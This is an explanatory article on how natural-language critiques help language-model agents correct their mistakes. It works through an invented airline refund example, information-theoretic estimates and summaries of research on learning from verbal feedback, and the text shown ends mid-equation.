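# Natural-language critiques of agent failures as corrective feedback

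## What does a critique tell an agent that a bare rejection does not?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions and sees the result of each before it chooses the next. An action may be a tool call, such as a query to a booking database, or a message to a customer. When an agent fails, the people who run it can mark the attempt as wrong, or they can provide a critique, which explains in words what went wrong. The person or model that writes the critique is the critic. Human teachers have always given critiques, but machine learners mostly could not use them, because the learner must already understand ordinary language. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a set of test environments for learning from language feedback, gives this requirement as the main reason the approach drew little attention before large language models.

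The main question about critiques is whether naming a fault corrects an agent more precisely than rejecting the attempt does. A precise correction removes the fault without changing what was already fine.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent picks an action aₜ at turn *t* based on the history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). Here o₁ is the task as the agent first sees it, and each later *o* is an observation, either the result of a tool call or a reply from the user. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ, oₙ₊₁). A grader scores the whole trajectory 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the paper's customer-service tasks, an attempt could last up to 40 agent turns, so a single 0 may apply to 40 separate decisions.

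### An airline agent that makes one mistake

Take an invented airline. A customer writes that she wants to cancel the Friday flight she booked this morning and get her money back. She paid $240 by credit card, and her profile also holds a gift card. The agent takes four steps:

1. It looks up the booking.
2. It cancels the booking without asking her to confirm.
3. It refunds $240 to the gift card.
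4. It replies: "Cancelled. Refund issued."

Only the third step is a mistake, because this airline must refund a cancelled booking to the original payment method. A customer who changes to a cheaper flight, however, can choose whether the difference goes to a gift card or a credit card. The other steps are fine, since a plain request to cancel counts as confirmation, bookings less than a day old can be cancelled, and no rule covers the tone of messages.

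The two refund rules come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer-service desks, each with a written policy for the agent to follow. One desk serves an airline with 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. The invented airline in the example is less strict about confirmation than this one, whose policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before it updates the booking database. Zeng and colleagues, who trained agents on this benchmark, instructed their critic to check for cancellations made without confirmation. Under those rules the same four steps would contain two faults, because whether a step is a fault depends on the rules in force as well as on the trajectory.

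Now suppose the agent learns only that its attempt was wrong. Any feature of a failed attempt that could explain the rejection is a candidate fault, and this short trajectory has plenty:

- The agent may have opened the wrong booking, or failed to check who was writing.
- The booking may not have been open to cancellation.
- The agent may have needed a confirmation first.
- The refund may have gone to the wrong place, or been the wrong amount.
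- The message may have been too curt, or it should have mentioned when the money would arrive.

If an agent takes four steps, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of faulty and sound steps, even with only one possible fault per step. A bare rejection rules out only the combination in which all four steps were sound. If the 16 were equally likely, the rejection would carry log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits of information, whereas identifying the true combination takes 4 bits. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yes-or-no reward as a single bit per attempt, but that is the maximum. An agent that fails most of the time gets much less than a bit from another rejection.

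### Five forms of feedback

A critic who knows about the refund has several ways to respond, and most of them leave something for the agent to guess.

| Form of feedback | In the airline example | What the agent must still guess |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | "Incorrect", or a reward of 0 | Which step was at fault, and why |
| Preference label | A second attempt, with a credit-card refund and a warmer message, marked as the better one | Whether the refund or the message decided it |
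| Corrected action | "Refund $240 to the credit card" | Why that card: because it paid, or because gift cards are off limits? |
| Demonstration | A complete trajectory by a competent agent | Which of its differences from the failed attempt matter |
| Critique | "The refund should have gone to the card that paid" | Whatever the critic left out |

Song and colleagues place text feedback in the middle of this range. It holds more information than a reward or a preference label, and it is easier to produce than a full demonstration. Turning a critique into a score discards most of that information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos. Both might earn a reward of 0.8, though their writers need different advice.

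How much do the extra words help in practice? Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran a fairly clean comparison on single answers, without agents. They took a strong model's answers to difficult questions, mostly in code and mathematics, and had another model plant an error in each: a swapped name, a reversed condition, a missing detail, or a cause exchanged for its effect. A model then tried to improve the damaged answer, with one of three levels of feedback or with none. With no feedback, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the errors. The rate rose to 89.7% with a bare statement that something was wrong, 92.8% with a description of the problem, and 95.6% with instructions for fixing it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B the same four conditions gave 49.2%, 59.5%, 65.9% and 80.8%. (The paper's main text puts the smaller model's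 first and last figures at 42.7% and 77.9%, so the exact size of its gain is a little uncertain.)

A bare rejection has some value because it prompts the agent to check its work again. A capable model can often find a planted error this way, since the error conflicts with the model's existing knowledge. A violation of a company's own refund rule is harder to find. The agent may spot it by rereading its instructions if they include the rule, but if they don't, rereading won't show where the money should have gone.

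### The five parts of a critique

Here is a full critique of the airline agent:

> At step three you refunded the gift card, but the customer had paid for this booking with the credit card. Refunds for cancelled bookings go back to the original payment method, so you should have refunded the $240 to the credit card. This rule applies only to cancellations; customers who change flights choose which card to use.

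Its five sentences correspond to five parts: the place of the fault, the diagnosis, the rule, the repair and the scope.

Knowing where a failure occurred helps because graders usually judge whole attempts. *NLPG* (2026) describes a method for improving agents built from several modules, motivated by the problem that task evaluation shows whether a run succeeded but not which module caused a failure. In the airline example, knowing only where the failure occurred would narrow the search from four steps to one.

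Diagnosis identifies what went wrong, and repair gives the action the agent should have taken. The two are easy to conflate because a diagnosis often implies the repair. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) includes a small experiment that separates them. The researchers forced simulated household robots to make mistakes and gave some of them "hindsight" feedback, which reflects on the wrong action, rather than "foresight" feedback, which gives the next correct one. Hindsight helped a great deal after the robot had moved in the wrong direction or had picked up an object when it should have put one down. It helped less when the robot had used the wrong method to open a bin. This is likely because the mistakes left different numbers of alternatives. Ruling out picking up leaves putting down, but a bin might open by pedal, by lifting or by grasping, so ruling out one method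 leaves two. Similarly, ruling out one card leaves the airline agent with one option if the customer has two cards on file, but with two options if she has three.

An agent can apply a correction to other cases if the correction states the rule. "Refund the credit card" works for this booking, but "refund the original payment method" also works for one bought with a travel certificate. The critic has to know the rule to state it, and critics often know things the agent does not. Zeng and colleagues gave their critic the reference solution and grading criteria for every task. Facts that are available to the critic but hidden from the agent are called privileged information.

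A correction's scope is the set of situations it is meant to cover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that natural-language feedback can be given at any level of detail or abstraction. This flexibility is useful, but it lets a critic write "refunds" while thinking only of cancellations. The airline correction could then be misapplied to flight changes, which resemble cancellations but follow a different rule. Even benchmark writers can confuse the two. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for customer-service chatbots, found a test item involving a customer who only wanted to cancel. Its reference answer had the chatbot request a payment or refund method, which is a step for changing a flight.

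Few critiques have all five parts. Zeng and colleagues asked their critic for one sentence on the fault, followed by "Instead:" and the literal correct action. Because the critic judged one turn at a time, its critiques give a place, a diagnosis and a repair, sometimes a rule, and rarely a scope. Cheng and colleagues let experimenters switch on five kinds of feedback separately: a verdict on performance, an explanation of a good past action, an explanation of a bad one, a suggestion for the next action, and a warning against one. This scheme has switches for diagnosis and repair but none for rule or scope.

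Ordinary users give even less. In an earlier study, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sorted users' replies to chatbots, separating those that only point out an error from those that also add information about it. In the 300 conversations they labelled by hand, both kinds were less common than repeating or rephrasing the request, or asking for clarification.

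### What weaker critiques would do

A critique of the same attempt could be less useful in three ways. It could be vague ("Be more careful with refunds"), incomplete ("The refund should not have gone to the gift card"), or mistaken ("You should not have cancelled").

Suppose the agent habitually refunds to the gift card whenever a customer has one on file, and takes each critique literally. Three new customers each have a credit card and a gift card on file, and each makes a request that the rules allow.

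| Feedback | Cancel a booking paid by credit card | Cancel a booking paid by gift card | Move to a cheaper flight, with the difference to a gift card |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refunds the gift card: wrong | Refunds the gift card: right | Refunds the gift card: right |
| Full critique | Refunds the credit card: right | Refunds the gift card: right | Refunds the gift card: right |
| Vague | Asks extra questions, then refunds the gift card: wrong | Asks extra questions, then refunds the gift card: right, but slower | Asks extra questions, then refunds the gift card: right, but slower |
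| Incomplete | Refunds the credit card: right | Refunds the credit card: wrong | Turns down the gift card: wrong |
| Mistaken | Refuses to cancel: wrong | Refuses to cancel: wrong | Refunds the gift card: right |

The vague critique only names a topic. The agent can respond only by being more cautious, which doesn't tell it which card to use. The incomplete critique is more misleading because it is true. It fixes the request most like the original failure, so a quick check would suggest that the correction had worked, but it breaks two requests that the uncorrected agent handled properly. Adding the rule without the scope would fix the second request but leave the third at risk, because the agent might send the difference to the credit card regardless of the customer's choice.

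The mistaken critique leads the agent to give up a correct action and keep the faulty one. If it cancels a booking again, it will still send the refund to the gift card. But an agent need not accept such a correction without checking it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), which studies text-based agents in simulated physical settings, proposes that an agent treat a user's correction as a hypothesis until its own observations support or contradict it, or until it has actively checked. The airline agent could look up the booking, see that the customer made it that morning, and conclude that the cancellation was correct.

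### Accurate change and narrow change

Going by the table, we could measure whether a correction produces accurate change and whether it produces narrow change. The change is accurate if the fault disappears wherever the correction applies, which here means every cancellation, whichever card was used. It is narrow if all other behaviour stays the same, both in other situations, such as flight changes, and in the sound parts of the same job. After a correction about refund destinations, the agent should still look up bookings as before and should not start demanding confirmations that the airline never wanted.

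Neither measure is very useful alone. An agent that refuses every cancellation will never misdirect a cancellation refund again, but only because it no longer provides the service. An agent that ignores every critique fixes nothing, even though it also makes no unwanted changes. The incomplete critique does badly on both measures. On the second request, it leads the agent to make the original mistake in reverse, refunding a card that wasn't used to pay. On the third, it leads to over-application, the use of a correction outside its scope. A fair test therefore needs requests like all three in the table, including the near-scope one.

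In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish three places where developers can use a critique, mainly by how long its effect lasts. In the current prompt, the critique helps the agent revise its attempt, and the revised version is called a refinement. This effect ends with the episode. In a stored memory, the critique provides a lesson the agent can retrieve for later customers, without any change to the model. In training, the critique changes the model's weights and therefore all of the agent's later behaviour. A bad critique does more harm the longer its effect lasts. "You should not have cancelled" in a prompt spoils one conversation, but Tayal and colleagues warn that poor-quality memories keep propagating their mistakes, and an error in the weights affects every later customer.

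## Can an explanation settle which of several possible faults was meant?

A critique is evidence about which candidate fault caused the rejection. How much the agent learns from it depends on how often the critic is right, and can be measured using information theory.

Five of the airline agent's candidate faults are the wrong booking, an ineligible cancellation, a skipped confirmation, a misdirected refund and a curt message. If exactly one of these is the real fault and the agent's information makes all five equally likely, its uncertainty is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely answers.

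A critic now names the refund. She names the true fault 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. The agent should therefore give the refund a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.05. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 4 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 1.12 bits,

so the critique carried 1.20 bits, about half of what the agent needed.

| How often the critic names the true fault | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information carried (bits) |
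|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2.32 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 1.65 |
| 80% | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 0 |

At 20% accuracy the critic is guessing, so her critique doesn't help the agent identify the fault. The first few errors lose the most information. Going from perfect accuracy to 90% loses 0.67 bits, because even a small doubt about the named fault makes all four alternatives possible again.

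The agent may also start with one fault rated more likely than the others. Suppose it initially assigned a 60% probability to having skipped a confirmation and 10% to each of the other faults. The same critique would raise the probability of the refund fault from 10% to 64% and lower that of the skipped confirmation to 24%. A fairly reliable critic can therefore outweigh a strong prior, provided the agent has an accurate estimate of the critic's reliability.

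### How many bare verdicts is a critique worth?

The number of verdicts an agent needs to find the fault depends on which candidates it repairs in each attempt. With five candidates, it could repair two and try again. If the new attempt passes, the fault was one of those two, and if it fails, the fault is one of the other three. Splitting the remaining candidates this way each time takes 2.4 verdicts on average and never more than three. Repairing one candidate per attempt takes 2.8 on average and sometimes four.

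One well-chosen verdict leaves 1.35 bits of uncertainty and two leave 0.40, so the 80% critique removes slightly more uncertainty than one verdict. An agent that reads the critique and tests the named fault first needs 1.4 further verdicts on average to be certain, compared with 2.4 without the critique.

Well-chosen attempts are hard to find, though. Some repairs can't be tried together. For example, an agent that declines to cancel a booking can't also send its refund somewhere new. An attempt can also pass with a needless repair in it. If only the refund's destination was wrong, an agent that redirects the refund and adds a confirmation will pass, with no sign that the confirmation was unnecessary. If the agent stops there, it will keep the extra step.

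### A theory of learning from feedback in words

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of elimination into a general theory. An agent repeatedly picks an action from a finite list and receives feedback in words. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A hidden hypothesis, which is a text describing the problem, determines the reward and feedback for every action. The agent's regret is the gap between the best action's reward and the reward of the action it took, summed over all rounds. The theory covers single decisions, so an airline agent's whole trajectory would have to count as one action.

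The agent interprets feedback through a hypothesis verifier, which gives a hypothesis a penalty of 0 if it is consistent with the feedback and a positive penalty otherwise. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to a software unit test, since passing doesn't prove that a hypothesis is true. Their example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent bets on heads and the feedback is "match", 0 is ruled out, but 0.1 and 0.5 remain possible. A comment that the coin seems tail-heavy could also rule out 0.5.

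How quickly does feedback narrow things down? The measure that Xu and colleagues propose is the transfer eluder dimension. Take some earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ, a new action a, and a small tolerance ε. The new action is ε-transfer dependent on the earlier ones if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ with

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓₘᵢₙ(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²

also has |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. Here O is the feedback that η′ would generate, ℓ is the verifier's penalty for η, ℓₘᵢₙ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could get on the same feedback, and r is the reward under each hypothesis. In plainer terms, if η fits the feedback from a world where η′ is true, the two must predict nearly the same reward for the new action. When some pair breaks this condition, the new action is independent of the earlier ones, because the feedback so far hasn't settled its reward.

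The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, for some tolerance of at least ε. When the dimension is small, feedback on a few actions is enough to determine the rewards of all the others. The measure adapts the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for agents that learn from rewards, to agents that infer rewards from verbal feedback.

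A worked example shows how much the form of feedback matters. The agent must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, each chosen from k options, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last column gives the upper bounds for four steps with ten options each.

| Feedback | How the dimension grows | Bound for L = 4, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right (the reward) | kᴸ | 10,000 |
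| The number of the first wrong step | k × L | 41 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 4 |
| The whole correct chain | constant | 1 |

With the reward alone, the agent has to try whole chains one by one. If it is told which step went wrong first, it knows that every earlier step was right and can search one step at a time. If it is given the correction for that step, it doesn't have to search within the step either, so the number of options no longer affects how many attempts it needs.

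Xu and colleagues call the step number an "explanation", but in the terms of the airline critique it gives only the place of the fault. Place alone can be enough when each step has just two options. In another of their examples, the agent must guess a string of zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each digit right or wrong. A 20-digit string has over a million possible values, but the dimension is 1 because the agent can flip every wrong digit after one try. None of these examples includes a critique that states a rule, though such a critique might correct several steps at once.

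The main theorem concerns an algorithm called HELiX, which keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback reasonably well. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it acts on whichever surviving hypothesis promises the highest reward. Over T actions its regret is at most of order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

leaving out some logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per action shrinks toward zero. A companion result compares words with rewards. If the verifier can separate any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, then the transfer eluder dimension, with the penalty suitably scaled, is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension. On this measure, a critique that also contains the verdict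 is never harder to learn from than the verdict alone.

Under HELiX's rule, the agent doesn't always need to know which of the five faults is real to choose its next action. If a credit-card refund is the best action under every remaining hypothesis, the agent can send the refund without resolving their other differences.

The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, that the agent can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis, and that it has a verifier that can interpret the feedback. It also assumes that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

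We can check this last condition on the critic of the five faults, using a verifier that gives a penalty of 1 to every fault she doesn't name. At 80% accuracy, the true fault has an average penalty of 0.2 and each of the others 0.95, so repeated critiques with independent errors will identify the true fault. At 20%, all five average 0.8, so the feedback is still unbiased but can't distinguish the faults. Xu and colleagues note that uninformative feedback, such as random text, makes the dimension infinite. Below 20%, the true fault has the highest average penalty and the condition fails.

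A critic can also fail it despite high average accuracy. Suppose she is right 92.5% of the time on four of the faults, but when the real fault is a skipped confirmation, she blames the refund 70% of the time and the confirmation 30% of the time. Her average accuracy across the five faults is still 80%, yet with this verifier the agent would blame the refund for a skipped confirmation however many critiques it read. The theory does allow for small biases. If the verifier is wrong by up to Δ on average, the bound gains a term of order √Δ times the number of actions.

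It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real agents. The dimension is a tool for analysis, and Xu and colleagues say that nobody can estimate it directly for a language model. It can also overstate a task's difficulty, since it may be infinite when the feedback names the best action, even though an agent could solve the task by following that feedback. In their experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the hypotheses and scored the actions for a practical version of HELiX. This version earned more reward at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did with one line of reasoning per move, but it used about four times as many tokens. When the researchers checked ten Battleship games by hand, the true hypothesis was among the candidates at about 96% of the steps. But the feedback in both games is always accurate, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would work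 with critics who make mistakes.

### When the reward fits three rules equally well

An agent that chose its attempts well could use verdicts alone to find which of the five faults was meant. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) built a task in which no number of verdicts would be enough.

The agents, unlike language models, began with no knowledge of language and learned by trial and error from rewards. Each one moved around a simulated room and earned a reward for picking the odd one out from a group of objects. During training, the same object was odd in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could follow any one of these features and collect the same rewards. The rewards therefore provided none of the log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of information needed to choose between three equally likely rules.

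Some of the agents also received explanations, which the environment generated automatically. One kind described the object in front of the agent, and the other followed a choice and gave the reason that choice was right or wrong. Each agent's explanations mentioned only one feature. The agent had to learn to predict the explanations as a side task. Nobody told it how to use them, and it didn't need them at test time.

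The test separated the features. One object was odd only in colour, another only in shape, another only in texture, and a fourth was not odd in any of them. Agents without explanations leaned toward colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents with explanations followed the explained feature more than 85% of the time. The shape and texture groups are the informative ones, since colour was already the default. The preference for colour is like the hunch about the skipped confirmation. Rewards could not have corrected it, because choosing by colour was always right during training.

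Lampinen and colleagues used other versions of the odd-one-out task to test whether any extra text would have had this effect. Explanations drawn at random, without regard to the room the agent was in, gave no benefit. Explanations that fitted the room but did not reflect what the agent was doing led to slower learning than full explanations did on the basic task, and gave no benefit on the hardest one. The effect therefore depended on both the content of the explanations and its connection to the agent's own behaviour.

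Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, repeated the deconfounding experiment with agents that never acted during training. The agents only learned to imitate recordings of an expert, who always picked the right object, and to predict the explanations that came with the recordings. At test they too consistently followed the feature that the explanations had named, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on the agent exploring for itself. This training is also closer to the way a language model first learns, from text that people wrote.

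Another experiment from 2022 let agents choose informative attempts. Only one feature counted in each episode, and the agent couldn't see which. For three trials it had a "magic wand" that could change one object's colour, shape or texture. It could make an object odd in one respect, pick it up, and see whether a reward followed. On the fourth trial the wand stopped working, each feature had a different odd object, and the right choice was worth ten times as much as before. An agent could in principle have learned the task from rewards alone, but Lampinen and colleagues found that only the agents with explanations learned it. The rewards could show which feature counted, but the agents first had to learn which tests to run, and the explanations helped them do that.

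These agents needed many repetitions of similar messages, whereas a person might learn from a single critique. They were also learning the words and the task at the same time. Giving them the explanations as input, without requiring them to predict anything, didn't help.

A model already trained on language can get more from an explanation it only reads. In the 2023 paper, Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a text version of the wand task. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and the test used the third. Chinchilla applied the strategy to the third feature only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so a casually written prompt might do worse.

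### When the critic and the agent see different things

In all of these experiments, the explanations referred to features that the agent could see. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) studied human teachers and learners who don't see the same things. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. Circles added points, squares subtracted them, and triangles were worth nothing, while the colour set the amount. The learner saw the colours and shapes but not their values. After each of ten rounds, a teacher who knew the values could help, either by typing messages or by playing the same round while the learner watched.

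Half the conditions let the teacher see the learner's screen as well. In the others the teacher saw only the values, with no colours or shapes. Scores averaged as follows across 164 pairs:

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Learners with no teacher also averaged 59, so written advice from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes gave learners almost no benefit, even though that teacher knew the value of every object on the screen. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see the colours and shapes.

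The messages suggest why. Teachers who shared the learner's view described general rules in terms of colours and shapes, and such words made up about 24% of what they wrote, compared with about 2% for the other teachers. The other teachers pointed to places and past moves instead, such as "top left corner is the best". That may have been true at the time, but the next round had a different layout.

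Sumers and colleagues also used the learners' choices in the last three rounds to estimate what the learners had come to value. Only those who got messages from a teacher with a shared view gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, a circle of one particular colour. Those who watched demonstrations put more weight on circles in general, which is a correct but broader rule. A demonstration is ambiguous in the same way as the odd-one-out training. If the teacher collects a pink circle, the reason could be the colour, the shape or both. A teacher could settle this in a message, but many described the best objects first and mentioned that triangles were worthless only later or not at all. Learners who got the more precise messages had total scores no higher than those who watched demonstrations.

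A language-model agent probably has less trouble understanding a critique's words than working out what they refer to. The agent and critic usually know the same vocabulary, but they may not have the same information. Suppose the airline's booking tool lists a customer's cards without showing which one was used to pay, and the critic writes, "Refund the card used to pay." The critique names the right fault clearly, but the agent still can't tell which card to choose. A critic that has the reference solution but can't see the tool's output is in much the same position as the teachers who saw only the values.

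Even partial misunderstanding makes a critique much less informative. The critic in the earlier example is right 80% of the time. If the agent connects her words to the fault she meant only three times in four, and otherwise to one of the other four faults at random, its chance of ending up with the true fault falls from 80% to about 61%, and the information it receives falls from 1.20 bits to 0.58. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, an agent like this has a faulty verifier. If it has no concept of an original payment method, the true hypothesis isn't among those it considers, and the guarantee no longer applies.

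Sumers and colleagues suggest first showing the general behaviour through demonstrations, then giving specific corrections in words. The airline agent could first see a few complete cancellations in which the refund goes back to the card that paid, and then read the rule. That would help only if each record showed which card had paid. Otherwise, the agent would need a better booking tool before it could use either the examples or the critique.

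## How is a written critique turned into training?

Training on a critique should change how the agent handles later requests that come without a critique. The four main methods all start from a task *x* (such as a customer's request), an attempt *y*, and a critique *c*. Two of them also train on the refinement *y′*.

| Method | What the model sees in training | What it learns to produce | What it sees at use |
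|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the refinement | The task | The refinement | The task |
| Reinforce the second attempt | The task | The refinement, if it earned more reward than the average first attempt | The task |
| Predict the critique | The task and the attempt | The critique | The task |
| Condition on the feedback | The critique, then the task | The attempt | A favourable comment, then the task |

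### Imitating the refinement

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) taught a model to write better summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, wrote a summary, and one of the researchers wrote a critique of it. InstructGPT then produced 20 refinements. A text-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare, picked the refinement closest in meaning to the critique. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen refinement from the post alone.

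With only 100 critiques, human evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those written by Reddit users in 51% of comparisons, versus 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the result is promising but uncertain. The method also needs a model that can act on a critique. When the researchers asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, while a version with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7% of the time.

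The following year, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, collected 5,000 critiques from hired annotators, who had to address each summary's most important shortcoming. Picking refinements by similarity no longer worked on this more varied feedback, so the researchers asked a language model whether each of five refinements had incorporated the critique, and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". Evaluators preferred this choice to a random refinement 56% of the time. Taking the longest refinement did better, at 65%, though this method is specific to summaries.

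Fine-tuning then minimises

−log π(y* | x),

where y* is the chosen refinement and π(y* | x) is the probability that the model produces it from the task alone. This simple loss approximates a more ambitious goal, in which the model would produce every possible answer with a probability that rises with its quality. Nobody can sample from that ideal distribution, so the researchers sampled refinements instead. They assumed that the refinement process was equally likely to produce each one, and gave all the weight to the one with the best score. They justified the assumption by the high quality of the human feedback, but a good critique doesn't guarantee a good refinement. Only 57.4% of the chosen refinements fixed the main point of the critique.

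Even so, the resulting model beat the annotators' own summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on summaries that the annotators had written. (These annotators wrote much better summaries than the Reddit users had, so the 31.3% isn't comparable with the earlier 51%.)

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human critic with the model. They gave a helpful model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, then criticised and rewrote its answer when asked. The researchers ran four rounds of criticism and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing the instructions for each round at random from a list of 16 principles. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions from every round, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model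 useful.

To test whether the critiques mattered, Bai and colleagues also asked models to revise their answers without writing a critique first, and scored the results for harmlessness. Critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, although the scores with critiques were always slightly higher. These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that critiques improve harmlessness. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. One likely reason is that the request for a revision already listed the kinds of harm to remove, so the critique had little to add.

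The human critiques of summaries helped more. Scheurer and colleagues found that, before any selection, refinements beat the original summaries 59.4% of the time without a critique and 63.9% with one. The share that addressed the critique's main point rose from 30.8% without the critique to 49.6% with it. The critiques therefore improved overall quality modestly but made refinements much more likely to fix the fault they named.

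Suppose the airline agent reads the full critique and tries again on a fresh copy of the booking. It refunds the $240 to the credit card, and fine-tuning teaches it to take the same steps when it sees only the customer's request. The training example contains the credit-card refund, but not the rule that refunds go to the original payment method, or the fact that this rule covers only cancellations. Like most demonstrations, the example fits more than one rule. The airline would also need examples of bookings paid by gift card to teach the rule, and examples of flight changes to teach its scope.

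If the agent ignores the critique, its refinement repeats the gift-card refund, and training on it reinforces the original mistake. If the agent misreads the critique and refuses to cancel, it learns to refuse. Only the selection step can prevent these outcomes, and a selector that checks whether the refinement follows the critique could still miss other problems, such as the agent asking for confirmation when it didn't before.

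Some evidence also suggests that the method changes a model a lot. Scheurer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on refinements moved the model's output distribution further than fine-tuning on human summaries did. They had expected the opposite. The measurement doesn't show which behaviour changed, but it gives no reason to expect a narrow correction.

A more recent variant gives the model the critique as input during training. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a large teacher model criticise a smaller student's answers and write refined versions. The student then learned to produce the refined answer y′ from the task x, its own attempt y and the critique c, with the loss −log π(y′ | x, y, c). After training, the student gets only the task. The loss does not cover this case, but what the student learned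 still carried over in the main experiment, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 46.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.3% before training and 43.7% after learning from the teacher's direct answers.

They also tested the effect of irrelevant critiques in training. They trained three student models to produce the same refined answers from the same attempts, varying only the critiques. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the student with relevant critiques scored 31.7%, the one with the same generic sentence every time scored 26.7%, and the one with critiques of unrelated problems scored 18.3%. Irrelevant critiques thus did more harm than generic ones, though AMC23 is a small test, and on the larger MATH-500 the gaps were only a point or two.

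### Reinforcing the second attempt

Imitation has no independent check on whether a refinement succeeded. Song and colleagues add one by having a grader score both the first attempt and the refinement. Their tasks were puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, so each attempt was a single answer with no tool calls.

The obvious approach is to apply ordinary reinforcement learning to both attempts. This teaches the agent to respond well to critiques, but on most of the tasks its first attempts ended up about as good as those of an agent trained on rewards alone. Song and colleagues therefore added a form of self-distillation, which trains a model without the feedback in view to match what it does with the feedback in view. Some versions match the model's predictions one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. This version works on whole answers. For each second attempt,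 the update is

(R(y′) − b) ∇ log π(y′ | x).

Here R(y′) is the second attempt's reward, and b is the average reward of the first attempts at the same task. The last term is the change in the model's weights that makes y′ more likely when the model sees only the task. The agent becomes more likely to give that answer on its first attempt if the second attempt beats the average first attempt, and less likely if it falls short.

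Suppose the airline agent handles the same cancellation eight times and happens to refund the credit card only once, so b = 1/8. The agent reads the critique and retries the seven failed attempts. Six retries refund the credit card and get a weight of 7/8. In the seventh, the agent ignores the critique and refunds the gift card, so that retry gets a weight of −1/8. An agent that misread the critique and refused to cancel would get the same small push away from its answer. The grader can catch errors that imitation might copy, provided it checks for them. If it checks only the final refund, training will also reinforce a needless request for confirmation in a successful attempt.

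When b comes from the first attempts, the agent keeps learning from successful second attempts until the first attempts succeed too. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, instead compares each reward with the average of its own group, which here would be the second attempts. If all seven succeeded, none would beat the average, and the agent would learn nothing from them. With a 95% chance of success on each second attempt, this would happen about 70% of the time.

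Song and colleagues made another choice that is less tidy in theory. The second attempts come from an agent that has read the critique, so an unbiased estimate of how to improve first attempts would weight each one by

π(y′ | x) / π(y′ | x, y, c).

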